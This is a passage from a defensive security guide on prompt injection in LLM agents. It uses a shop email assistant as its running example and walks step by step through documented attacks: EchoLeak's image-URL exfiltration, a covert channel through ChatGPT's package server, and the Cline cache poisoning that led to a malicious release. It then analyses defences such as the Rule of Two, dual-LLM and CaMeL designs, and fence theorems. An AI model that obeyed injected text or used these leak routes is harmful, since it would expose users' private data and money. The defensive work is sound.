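An attacker can use text meant for human readers to deceive people who trust the assistant, as with the false approval in the staff summary. A customer might also enter card details on a phishing page because the link came in a genuine reply from the shop. This is harder to spot than ordinary phishing because the message comes from the shop's real address. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists phishing through email templates among the risks of passing on a model's output unchecked.

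Displayed output can do harm before anyone has read it. An image's address can carry stolen orders, just as a fetched link can. Browsers usually load images automatically, whereas a displayed link needs a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. An email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. A browser may also run script that a model has written, unless the software first turns it into harmless text. Links and images can be displayed safely, but the designer first has to recognise the display as a sink.

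If the assistant opens the address itself, the request may not pass through the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, in which hidden text in an email made the agent collect data from the user's Gmail and open an address containing that data. The request came from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. To notice such a leak, a shop has to log requests where the assistant makes them.

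Tool calls run with the assistant's permissions, so they can leak data, pay out money or delete records. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a model writes a query that deletes every table in a database, and the software runs it without checking. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole query. OWASP advises developers to check the model's requests as they would any other user's. Tools can also run up costs. Fu and colleagues trapped coding agents in repeated debugging, which used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the same tasks normally take.

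A tool that runs code needs a separate judgement, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. A command can read files, open network connections and use any password it can reach. The designer therefore has to judge everything that the account running the code can access. The harm can be greater in a build system, which turns source code into the program that users install, because an attacker who can run commands there may be able to change what every user runs.

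Memory and messages to other agents often do no harm by themselves, but they help an attack last and spread. A hostile sentence in memory can enter new conversations long after the owner has deleted the email it came from. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist and to steal private information from users' memories. Fu and colleagues got a compromised agent to write hostile text into a new project file, which then influenced an agent that had just started with an empty context. After such an attack, the owner has to find and delete every stored copy, including copies in places outsiders can't write to directly.

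### Why actions are usually worse, and when words are enough

Designers are right to look at tools first. A false sentence does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, and that person may notice something odd, ask a colleague, or lack the authority to do what the sentence suggests. A tool call takes effect at once and at any hour, and the assistant can repeat it for every hostile mail. Some calls can't be reversed, such as one that sends the shop's customer list to a stranger.

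But text alone can do harm when its reader has more power than the assistant. The shop's code may limit the assistant to refunding a single kettle, while the manager who reads its summary can pay €3,000. An attacker who can't get past the limit may persuade the manager to pay by getting a convincing lie into the summary, so the summary needs as much care as a payment tool. For example, the shop could require the manager to check any approval the summary mentions against the shop's own records.

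An attacker can also do harm without any tool when the model's output is itself the decision, such as a score in a review of a scientific paper. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, six of the 37 attack studies involve attempts to change a score that a model gives. A reply can also lead directly to injury, without any further action by the assistant. For example, a customer may be scalded if the assistant says that a kettle with a cracked lid is safe to use.

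### The lethal trifecta

Data theft requires three things at once, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The attacker wants the private data, uses the untrusted content to give the model instructions, and gets the data back through the outside communication. The shop's assistant has all three, since it can look up orders, reads strangers' mail, and can send replies and open links.

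Willison lists 14 earlier reports of such attacks on commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This makes commercial sense because customers need an assistant that can use private data and outside content, but few need it to load images from unknown servers. People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to block that route for them. Even a single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that an attacker had written, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code publicly.

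The shop could remove any one of the three elements.

| Element removed | What the shop would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Each mail gets its own context, and lookups return only the verified sender's own orders | Undeserved refunds, false summaries, harmful advice |
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only what staff write themselves, and no names or notes from customers | Mistakes by the model and misuse by staff |
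| Outside communication | The assistant sends no replies and opens no links, and the summary shows neither links nor images | Undeserved refunds, false summaries |

Each change stops the theft of customers' data only if it removes the element completely. Limiting the lookup, for example, fails if the shop treats the sender's address as proof of identity. An attacker can forge another customer's address, get the assistant to look up that customer's orders, and take the data out through a link, even though the reply goes to the real customer. Closing the way out fails if the model writes the text that a refund may put on the customer's card statement, because that text can carry data. If an employee sends the replies that the assistant drafts, the employee has to notice when a draft lists someone else's orders.

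Removing untrusted content prevents the most harm, because it also stops strangers from triggering refunds or altering summaries, but it means the shop's assistant can no longer read mail.

The trifecta describes data theft, but most research on attacks concerns other harms. In 30 of the 37 attack studies in Wang and colleagues' survey, the goal is to make the system do or report something wrong. In four it is to get secret data, and in two it is to make the system slow or unavailable. These counts don't measure how often criminals try each kind of attack, but they suggest that a system without the trifecta can still be easy to abuse. Meta's later Rule of Two addresses part of this gap by also counting the ability to change things. The shop's designer can use the trifecta as a quick test for one serious harm, but still has to judge each sink separately.

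### EchoLeak: from an email to an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research team, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email, and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

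The source was an email, which could come from any address. The data then left in four steps.

1. The outsider wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. The hidden request was phrased for a human recipient, and Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. An employee asked Copilot about one of the topics. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and put everything into one context.
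3. The model's answer included an image whose address contained the most sensitive data in the context. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. It accepted images only from a list of approved servers, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address that it received. It passed the data on to the outsider's server.

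The sink was the automatic request for an image. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, which is ordinary use of the product.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), so customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June and knew of no attacks on customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Microsoft both rate the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside content. They also recommend keeping outside mail separate from internal documents in the model's context. This would do more than removing links, because a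 filter for one link notation won't catch another that someone discovers later.

Whoever approved the Teams server presumably thought of it as a source of images, but it could send requests anywhere. A designer who stops tracing at an approved server will miss a path like this one, so it's important to check whether each approved server forwards what it receives.

Willison lists prompt injection cases from before EchoLeak, so it is hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product that needed no particular behaviour from the victim and didn't limit which data the attacker could take. That is more plausible, though the claim comes from a company that sells protection against these attacks.

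### A shared package service that nobody had drawn

ChatGPT runs code in containers, closed environments that are supposed to keep each user's work separate. OpenAI gave these containers no direct access to the internet, but programs often need outside software packages, so every container could reach an internal JFrog Artifactory server that supplied them. On 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which showed that users' containers could exchange messages through this server.

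Artifactory can attach short notes, called properties, to the files it stores. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that each container's credentials let it change some of these notes as well as read them. The researchers wrote a note from one account and read it from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* adds that they could split longer data across several notes and reassemble it at the other end.

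The source was text that the victim brought into the chat, such as a shared conversation, a copied prompt or a custom version of ChatGPT. IlSoftware.it stresses that an attacker couldn't just pick an account and read its mail. The planted text made the victim's session check the package server for a task during its next ordinary answer. The session then carried out the task the attacker had left there, using the victim's permissions. In the demonstration, it read the victim's Gmail and wrote the results back to the server, where the attacker's session collected them. The victim saw a normal answer. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) mentions one visible trace, a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

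The sink was a note attached to a file on an internal package server, which few designers would think of as a way out. A typical diagram would show an arrow from the server to the container, for downloads. But the container's credentials also let it write to the server, and other users could read what it wrote. For the trifecta, then, any place where the assistant can write and the attacker can read counts as a channel to the outside, even if it isn't on the internet.

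OpenAI retired the server. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, the channel had already closed by the time Check Point finished its report. The repair removed this path, but anyone who runs a similar system has to look for others. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another unexpected route from the environment where ChatGPT runs code to the public internet. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports Check Point's claim that the later compromise of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began with the same internal service.

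To find such paths, a designer should start a container, list every service it can reach, and try to write to each one with the container's credentials. The designer should then use a second container, under another account, to try to read what the first one wrote. Studying the intended design won't reveal these paths. The shop should run the same test on any shared folder, cache or log that its assistant can use.

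### From a public issue to a software release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an AI agent to sort incoming issues, which are reports that anyone with a GitHub account can post on the project's public page. The agent used Claude and could run shell commands. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could have used this agent to reach the credentials used to publish Cline.

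The source was an issue title, which the software copied into the agent's prompt. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, traced the rest of the path in *Clinejection*, writing as adnanthekhan.

1. A hostile title could make the agent install a package that contained the attacker's code.
2. The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache, a store of files for reuse, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night.
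3. The attacker's code could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, and then put altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly job would load the altered files and run them, with access to the publishing credentials.

The first sink was the shell command, and the last was the software that Cline's users install. Separate credentials for the nightly version did not help, because they could also publish the main version. Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent ran the injected command in every attempt. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which had withstood more than 95% of single attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The agent's task probably made the difference, since installing a package is normal for a coding agent.

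Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer to several messages. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still valid to publish an altered version of the tool. It installed openclaw, a legitimate program, on users' computers without their consent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

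Nobody has shown for certain how the intruder got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the end of January and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he says the entry point is unclear. The confirmed facts are that the path existed for seven weeks and that someone used a stolen credential to publish software.

Cline cut the path in several places. It removed the agent and says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan writes that giving such an agent a shell is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Jobs with publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a method that ties each release to a particular run of the publishing job.

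Checking only the agent's permissions would have missed most of this. The agent could read the code and write to issues, which looks harmless for an agent that sorts reports. Step 4 of the tracing procedure would have led to the cache, because the agent's commands could write to it and the nightly job read from it. The nightly job contained no language model, so tracing also has to follow marked data through ordinary programs, for as long as any of them will run it as code.

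## Limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted text

After the stolen-token incident, Cline decided that no future automation of this kind would have a shell. The shop's model should likewise have nothing dangerous left to call, whatever a stranger's letter makes it generate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action, and its output must not endanger whoever or whatever reads it next. Narisetty and colleagues point to a classical precedent, Biba's integrity model, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to that data's integrity level and may no longer change anything at a higher level.

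Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely and describe six designs. In two of them, the dual-model and code-then-execute designs, the planning model never reads strangers' text. The other four are simpler, and each would remove part of what the shop's assistant can do now.

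### Action selector: choose from a fixed list

In the first design, the model only picks an entry from a list of actions that programmers wrote in advance. Ordinary code carries out the action and sends the result to the customer, and the result never goes back to the model. The shop would set it up like this:

1. List the requests that customers make most often and write a response to each in code, such as sending the status of the sender's latest order, sending a returns label, or passing the mail to an employee.
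2. Give the model the mail and the list, and ask for the number of one entry.
3. Reject any output that is not a number on the list.
4. Let code look up the order, fill in a fixed template and send it.

The model no longer receives order records or linked pages, so no paths start from the name field or the linked page. The list doesn't include issuing refunds or opening links, so no paths lead to those two sinks. Four of the 16 paths remain, from the mail body and the attachment to the reply and the staff summary. Through them, the sender can influence only which template comes back and which heading the code counts the letter under.

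Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design "trivially immune" to injection in an assistant that manages files for its owner. The shop can't claim that immunity, because its requests come from strangers, and a hostile message can always make the model pick the wrong entry. The design is safe only if the sender would be entitled to every action on the list. An entry that sends the orders of any customer named in the message would break that condition, because the sender could name someone else.

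This design makes a system less flexible. For a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a numerical measure of similarity to compare each request with a list of approved requests. An attacker might fool the comparison but could then trigger only an approved request. The chatbot would also refuse harmless questions that nobody had thought of. The design suits questions about deliveries and opening hours, but not questions such as whether a kettle with a cracked lid is safe.

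### Plan-then-execute: fix the calls before reading

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a plan before the software reads the calendar. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to mail the result to the boss's address, and the software makes exactly those calls. Text in an outsider's calendar invitation can't add a call, but it can change the whole message to the boss.

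The plan has to come from someone the shop trusts, so it can come from a standing instruction by the staff but not from a customer's letter. For each mail, the assistant looks up the sender's orders, drafts a reply, sends it to the sender and adds a line to the summary. This plan issues no refunds and opens no links, so it removes every path to those sinks, and the assistant never reads the linked page. Six paths remain, from each of the mail body, the attachment and the name field to both the reply and the summary. The hostile passage in the kettle complaint can no longer cause a refund, but it can still put anything from the model's context into the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could encode the data in non-printing characters, so even a careful employee might approve the reply without seeing them.

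A fixed plan also protects little if the planned calls are too general. In another of their examples, a file assistant commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could make the same two commands find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If the shop wanted to open customers' links, its code should copy each address unchanged from the mail and open it before looking up any orders, so that the address can't carry order data. The returned page would still be untrusted.

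Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail assistant with one trusted user to lose little by planning first, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on the content of the mails. The plan may need some flexibility, for example to notify a list of colleagues whom the assistant has yet to identify. Wang and colleagues see a bigger problem, because real agents often have to follow a configuration file or choose an action based on a condition. Most benchmarks contain only tasks that the prompt specifies completely, which makes defences that ignore whatever the agent reads along the way look better than they are. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with five kinds of context-dependent task and found that none of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast. Defences that restrict actions often used too many resources, up to three times the baseline,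 or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

The shop's work is closer to the tasks that Wang and colleagues describe. A letter about a kettle may call for a refund, a replacement or a safety warning, and nobody knows which until someone has read it. The staff could plan a branch for each case, but the sender could then choose the branch by what they write. That is acceptable if every branch is safe for any sender to choose, the same condition that applies to the action selector.

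### Map-reduce: read each letter separately

The staff summary needs a design that keeps one hostile letter from affecting the entries for the others. One such design is map-reduce, which applies the same operation to each item separately and then combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks for this month's invoices among many files and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model call, without tools, reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by writing an invoice.

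For the summary, each call would read one letter and return a category from a fixed list, such as delivery, fault or injury. Code would reject any other output, count the categories and list the letters under each. Someone writing a letter could no longer add a false manager's approval to the summary, because no category exists for that, or hide another customer's report of a burn. They could still get their own letter put in the wrong category. Someone with 500 addresses could also inflate the count of faults, unless the code counts only letters that match a genuine order.

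Ordinary code can safely do the second step if the result can tolerate a few false entries. If a model combines the results instead, the software has to restrict what the first step may return, for example to a number, because free-text notes on each letter would carry an injection into the summary. The shop loses detail as a result, and no model can notice that three customers describe the same burning smell in different words. Map-reduce works best for sorting, counting and searching.

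### Context minimisation: remove the request before answering

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's words from the context, and the model writes its answer from what is left.

In the shop, a first call would reduce the letter to a topic from a fixed list and an order number. Code would check both and fetch the order. A second call, in a new context without the letter, would write the reply from the topic and the order record. But the record includes the name field, so if a customer registered with instructions as their name, those instructions would still reach the second call. The shop has to leave the name out of the record it gives the second call and let code add it to the greeting.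 It also has to actually delete the letter, since telling the model to disregard it would leave every word in the context.

Because the second call receives only the topic and the record, it can't respond to anything else in the letter, such as a request for delivery before a wedding. This works well enough for a question about a delivery date, but poorly for a complaint.

| Design in the shop | What disappears | What remains |
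|---|---|---|
| Action selector | All paths from the name field and linked page, and all paths to refunds and fetched links | The letter influences which template and which heading code uses |
| Plan-then-execute | All paths from the linked page, and all paths to refunds and fetched links | The letter, attachment and name field can change the wording of the reply and summary |
| Map-reduce, for the summary | One letter's influence on the entries for other letters | A letter can put itself in the wrong category |
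| Context minimisation, for the reply | The letter's direct influence on the wording | The letter influences the topic and order number, and the name field still has a path unless code removes it |

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for any agent design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. A new session starts with a fresh context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

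Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot that reads a user's mail and answers it. A spam message could make it collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Email-Bot can avoid this in three ways:

- With B and C only, it reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- With A and C only, it has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- With A and B only, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

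The shop can't use the first, because its customers are strangers. The second would suit an assistant that answers general questions without access to orders. The third describes an assistant that looks up orders and drafts replies for an employee to send.

An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C, browses the internet, and then switches permanently to internal data with its communication disabled. The switch must also disable state changes, or a web page the agent read earlier could still make it alter internal records.

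In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule as an extension of his lethal trifecta. He later objected, in a Hacker News thread of the same title (simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changes of state as "safe". That pair can do harm without any private data, and making an exception for it would complicate the rule. Meta accepted the criticism and relabelled the diagram, explaining that the rule is a minimum bar against the most severe consequences and is not sufficient for security.

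Whether the rule requires supervision can depend on what counts as a sensitive system. If the shop's refund tool counts, an assistant that reads mail and issues refunds has all three properties and needs supervision. If only the customer database counts, the same assistant has just two, so it passes and can pay refunds to anyone who writes in. The first reading is safer, but it doesn't help when an assistant has only properties A and B. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can only report to staff satisfies the rule, yet its summary can still mislead a manager into paying €3,000. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't address.

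### When a leak counts as the attacker's doing

A rule that counts properties can't show whether a particular plan leaks. That requires a definition of a leak, which is hard to write for an agent whose job is to give people information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) begins with the strictest definition, noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the secrets, whatever text the attacker sends. A system fails if the attacker could tell apart two runs that differ only in the secret data.

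A useful agent nearly always fails this test. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. The user wants this, but the reply depends on a private calendar. Similarly, noninterference would stop the shop from telling a customer that the kettle left the warehouse on Tuesday, because the date comes from a private order record. The shop could write a policy that lists what the assistant may reveal, but it would need a separate policy for every task.

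Failing an agent in a test whenever its model obeys injected text wouldn't help, because obeying can be harmless. Someone might skip the proper meeting request and instead tell the calendar assistant to reveal the user's free hours. If the model obeys, the sender learns only what a meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol's solution is to compare the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan and has the same monitor, meaning the code that allows or denies each call, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The definition then has two parts:

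An agent leaks the difference between secrets s1 and s2 if a run with s1 and a run with s2 look different to the attacker when the attacker's input is the same in both.

The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent
also leaks every difference that the real agent leaks.
```

The reference agent starts with the same memory as the real one, but its attacker may send different text. The calendar assistant therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request would also have revealed the free hours. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no message could get the code out of the reference agent. The plan determines what the assistant may reveal, so the shop no longer has to write a separate policy, but a badly written plan that mails the customer list to everyone would also pass.

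Dongol also describes a case where an agent leaks a whole secret but still counts as relatively secure. The plan lets a sender guess the secret and replies only whether the guess is right, so a run without an injection gives away one yes or no. An injection then makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still meets the definition because, for any two possible secrets, some guess would have told them apart. A stricter version of the definition closes this gap by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret.

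### Why the fence has to come first

The most direct way to stop an injected call is to take the tool away. Dongol calls this a fence. The monitor keeps a set of tools the agent may use, removes the dangerous ones at a certain point, and silently denies any later call to them. Three small examples show when to remove them. In each, the agent reads an untrusted email and has a tool for sending messages.

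| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, remove the tool | The secret, and anything in the agent's memory |
| Middle | Read the email, remove the tool, read a secret | Anything that was already in memory |
| Early | Remove the tool, read the email | Nothing, because the monitor denies the call |

The late fence fails because the model can obey the email at any time after reading it, including between reading the secret and losing the tool. The middle fence removes the tool before the secret arrives, but the agent may still hold data from an earlier session, and an injected message can make it send that data out before the tool is removed. Only the early fence leaves no time between reading the email and losing the tool.

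The idea comes from processor security. Processors sometimes guess which instructions come next and execute them early, and attacks such as Spectre use this to steal data. A barrier in front of the leaking instruction can stop these attacks, because that instruction is already in the program. A prompt injection adds its own leaking call at a point nobody can know in advance, so the barrier has to come before anything that might contain the injection.

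The shop's model may read untrusted text before it opens the letter. An order record includes the name field, so looking up an order first already brings a stranger's text into the context. The limits have to be in place before the model reads either the record or the letter.

### What the fence theorem guarantees

Dongol proves that the early fence works for every plan. The theorem has these conditions:

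- The monitor removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives one back.
- Each instruction that the model obeys produces a single call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may put secrets into a call, but when it obeys can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The run is finite.

Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages that reach him, whichever text the model treats as an instruction. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent. They act identically until the first untrusted read. After that, the real agent may attempt extra calls while the reference agent waits, but the monitor denies each call without the attacker noticing. Both agents then take the plan's next step, so the attacker receives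 the same messages from both. Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified all of them, so any doubts should be about how well the conditions fit a real system.

A fence is hard to use in the shop because it also blocks planned uses of the tool. An assistant that loses its mail tool before reading a complaint can't answer it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too, and even a monitor that denied every call would pass. One of Dongol's examples removes every tool except the one that mails the user's chosen recipient. That works if the recipient is a friend, but the shop's recipient is a stranger who may have written the injection. The shop can have an employee send the reply, or it can leave the assistant a tool that writes only to the sender and keep other customers' data out of the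 context and the memory. The theorem doesn't cover injected calls to that tool, but such calls would have little data to leak.

A mail assistant runs all day, so it eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that restoring them in the same context is unsafe, because the model may still obey an old email. The safe way is to restore them only when a fresh session begins. A second theorem extends the guarantee to endless runs of this kind, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever without returning to the plan.

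"Fresh" has to include memory. In 2024 a researcher reported SpAIware, an attack in which a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT loaded the instruction and sent the user's messages out through an image address. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence fails if it goes up only when the agent reads a web page, because the instruction comes from memory. The fence holds if loading the memory also counts as an untrusted read. The shop should treat its saved refund reasons the same way.

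A limit on the number of calls is a weaker substitute. If the monitor allows one message per run, an injected message can use up that allowance before the plan sends its own reply, and the customer gets the reset code instead of the calendar. The limit protects the agent only if the plan sends its one message before it reads anything untrusted. Refusals can also leak information, because an attacker who sees an error message about a denied call may learn which permissions the user has, or even what the call contained.

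### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only leaks, not harmful acts that reveal no secret, such as an undeserved refund. The monitor would still deny a call to a refund tool behind the fence, but if the plan itself pays refunds, the theorem guarantees nothing about the amount.

More important for the shop, the theorem covers only extra calls, not an injection that changes the content of a planned reply. Dongol models such an injection as a program that makes no calls and only replaces a stored value with a secret. The plan then sends the secret, and the fence can't stop that call because the plan needs it. Discarding everything the injected program writes prevents the leak, but the shop can't discard the model's draft, because the draft is the reply. Plan-then-execute has the same limit.

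The guarantee also doesn't cover timing and other side channels, or tools whose answers depend on the question when the attacker controls those answers, such as a search engine he runs. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes either, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow. The shop's original assistant is one of these, so the shop would have to write a plan before the theorem could apply.

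The deployment must also match the model used in the analysis. Every tool call and every untrusted read has to pass through the monitor, and ordinary code has to run the plan so that the language model can't skip a step. ChatGPT's shared package service shows how easily a route can go unmonitored. A verdict applies only to the set of tools analysed. One of Dongol's example agents is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but leaks if it can do both. The shop therefore has to repeat the analysis whenever it adds a tool.

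### Which design to try first

The shop should choose a design for each task separately, starting with the one that gives the model the least freedom.

1. **Can a short list of prepared responses do the job?** If so, use the action selector. It doesn't fit if a large share of genuine letters ends up with an employee, or if someone proposes an entry that not every sender may have.
2. **Does the answer depend on a record more than on the customer's words?** Use context minimisation. It has failed once the second call keeps giving answers that miss the point and developers start passing it the customer's own sentences.
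3. **Does the task cover many documents and end in a count, a list or a selection?** Use map-reduce. If the staff need free-text notes to make sense of the result, the fixed categories are too poor for the task.
4. **Are the steps known before anyone opens the mail?** Write a fixed plan, and put a fence before the first untrusted read around every tool that the rest of the plan doesn't need. The plan doesn't fit if it keeps gaining branches, or if it relies on a tool as general as a shell.
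5. **Does the next step depend on what the letter says, in ways that no list covers?** None of the four designs will do. Either an employee approves each action, as the Rule of Two requires for an agent with all three properties, or the shop separates the model that plans from the model that reads.

At each step, the shop should first run the design on a week of ordinary mail without attacks and count how many letters it handles correctly. For the kettle shop, delivery questions would probably stop at the first step and the staff summary at the third. The complaint about the cracked lid goes to the fifth, because the right response depends on what the customer wrote.

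## Keep the planning model from reading untrusted text

To handle the complaint about the cracked lid, the assistant needs a model to read it. It is dangerous for that same model to then choose the tool calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models, so that the one with the tools never reads untrusted text.

### Two models and a controller

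The planning model takes requests from people the shop trusts and can call tools. The quarantined model reads letters, attachments and web pages but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may control everything it returns. A third component, the controller, is an ordinary program with no language model. It runs the tools, keeps the results in variables and passes only the variables' names to the planning model.

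Willison's example is a user who wants a summary of his latest email. In the shop, an employee might ask for a summary of the latest complaint:

1. The controller passes the employee's request to the planning model.
2. The planning model asks for the latest complaint and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the letter, stores its text under that name, and reports only that this step is complete.
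4. The planning model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the name with the letter's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model. It stores the answer as `$VAR2` and again reports only that the step is complete.
6. The planning model writes a message to the employee, with `$VAR2` where the summary belongs.
7. The controller puts the summary into the message and displays it.

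The hostile passage in the kettle complaint reaches the quarantined model in step 5 and may take it over completely. That model can only return text, which goes into a variable. The planning model's context holds the employee's request and two variable names, whatever the letter contains, so the passage can't add a call.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to pick a category from a fixed list, the controller can show the answer to the planning model after checking that it exactly matches an entry. Any other output stays hidden from the planning model, even after a second quarantined model has rewritten it, because an injection can survive rewriting. The same rule has to apply to error messages, since a tool that fails while processing a letter may quote from it.

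Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and with each new feature a programmer might let untrusted text reach the planning model. The separation also fails if an employee pastes a customer's letter into a request.

### The attacker can still change the values

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's control flow from its data flow. Control flow covers which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow covers how values reach the arguments and conditions of those calls. The dual-model pattern protects only the control flow.

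Willison learned of the resulting flaw two years later from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model correctly decides to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the name and address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it makes the same sequence of calls the user wanted.

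In the shop, the planning model might decide to find the order number in a letter, look up that order and send its details to the letter's writer. A hostile passage in the letter can make the quarantined model return someone else's order number. The writer can also do this without an injection by giving another customer's number as his own, and a quarantined model that ignored every hostile instruction would still pass that number on.

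Dongol's model of this pattern assumes that the attacker chooses how the quarantined model's answer depends on everything in the query, including any secrets. If the shop gives the quarantined model a letter together with ten customers' order records, an attacker who wrote the letter can choose which records end up in the answer. A query should therefore contain only the private data needed for the answer.

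### How CaMeL tracks each value

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. It works as follows:

1. The planning model receives the trusted request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python, without arbitrary loops.
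2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and states what type of value must come back, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value. The label records the value's sources and its permitted readers.
4. When the program computes a value from other values, the interpreter works out the new label from theirs.
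5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that someone wrote in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

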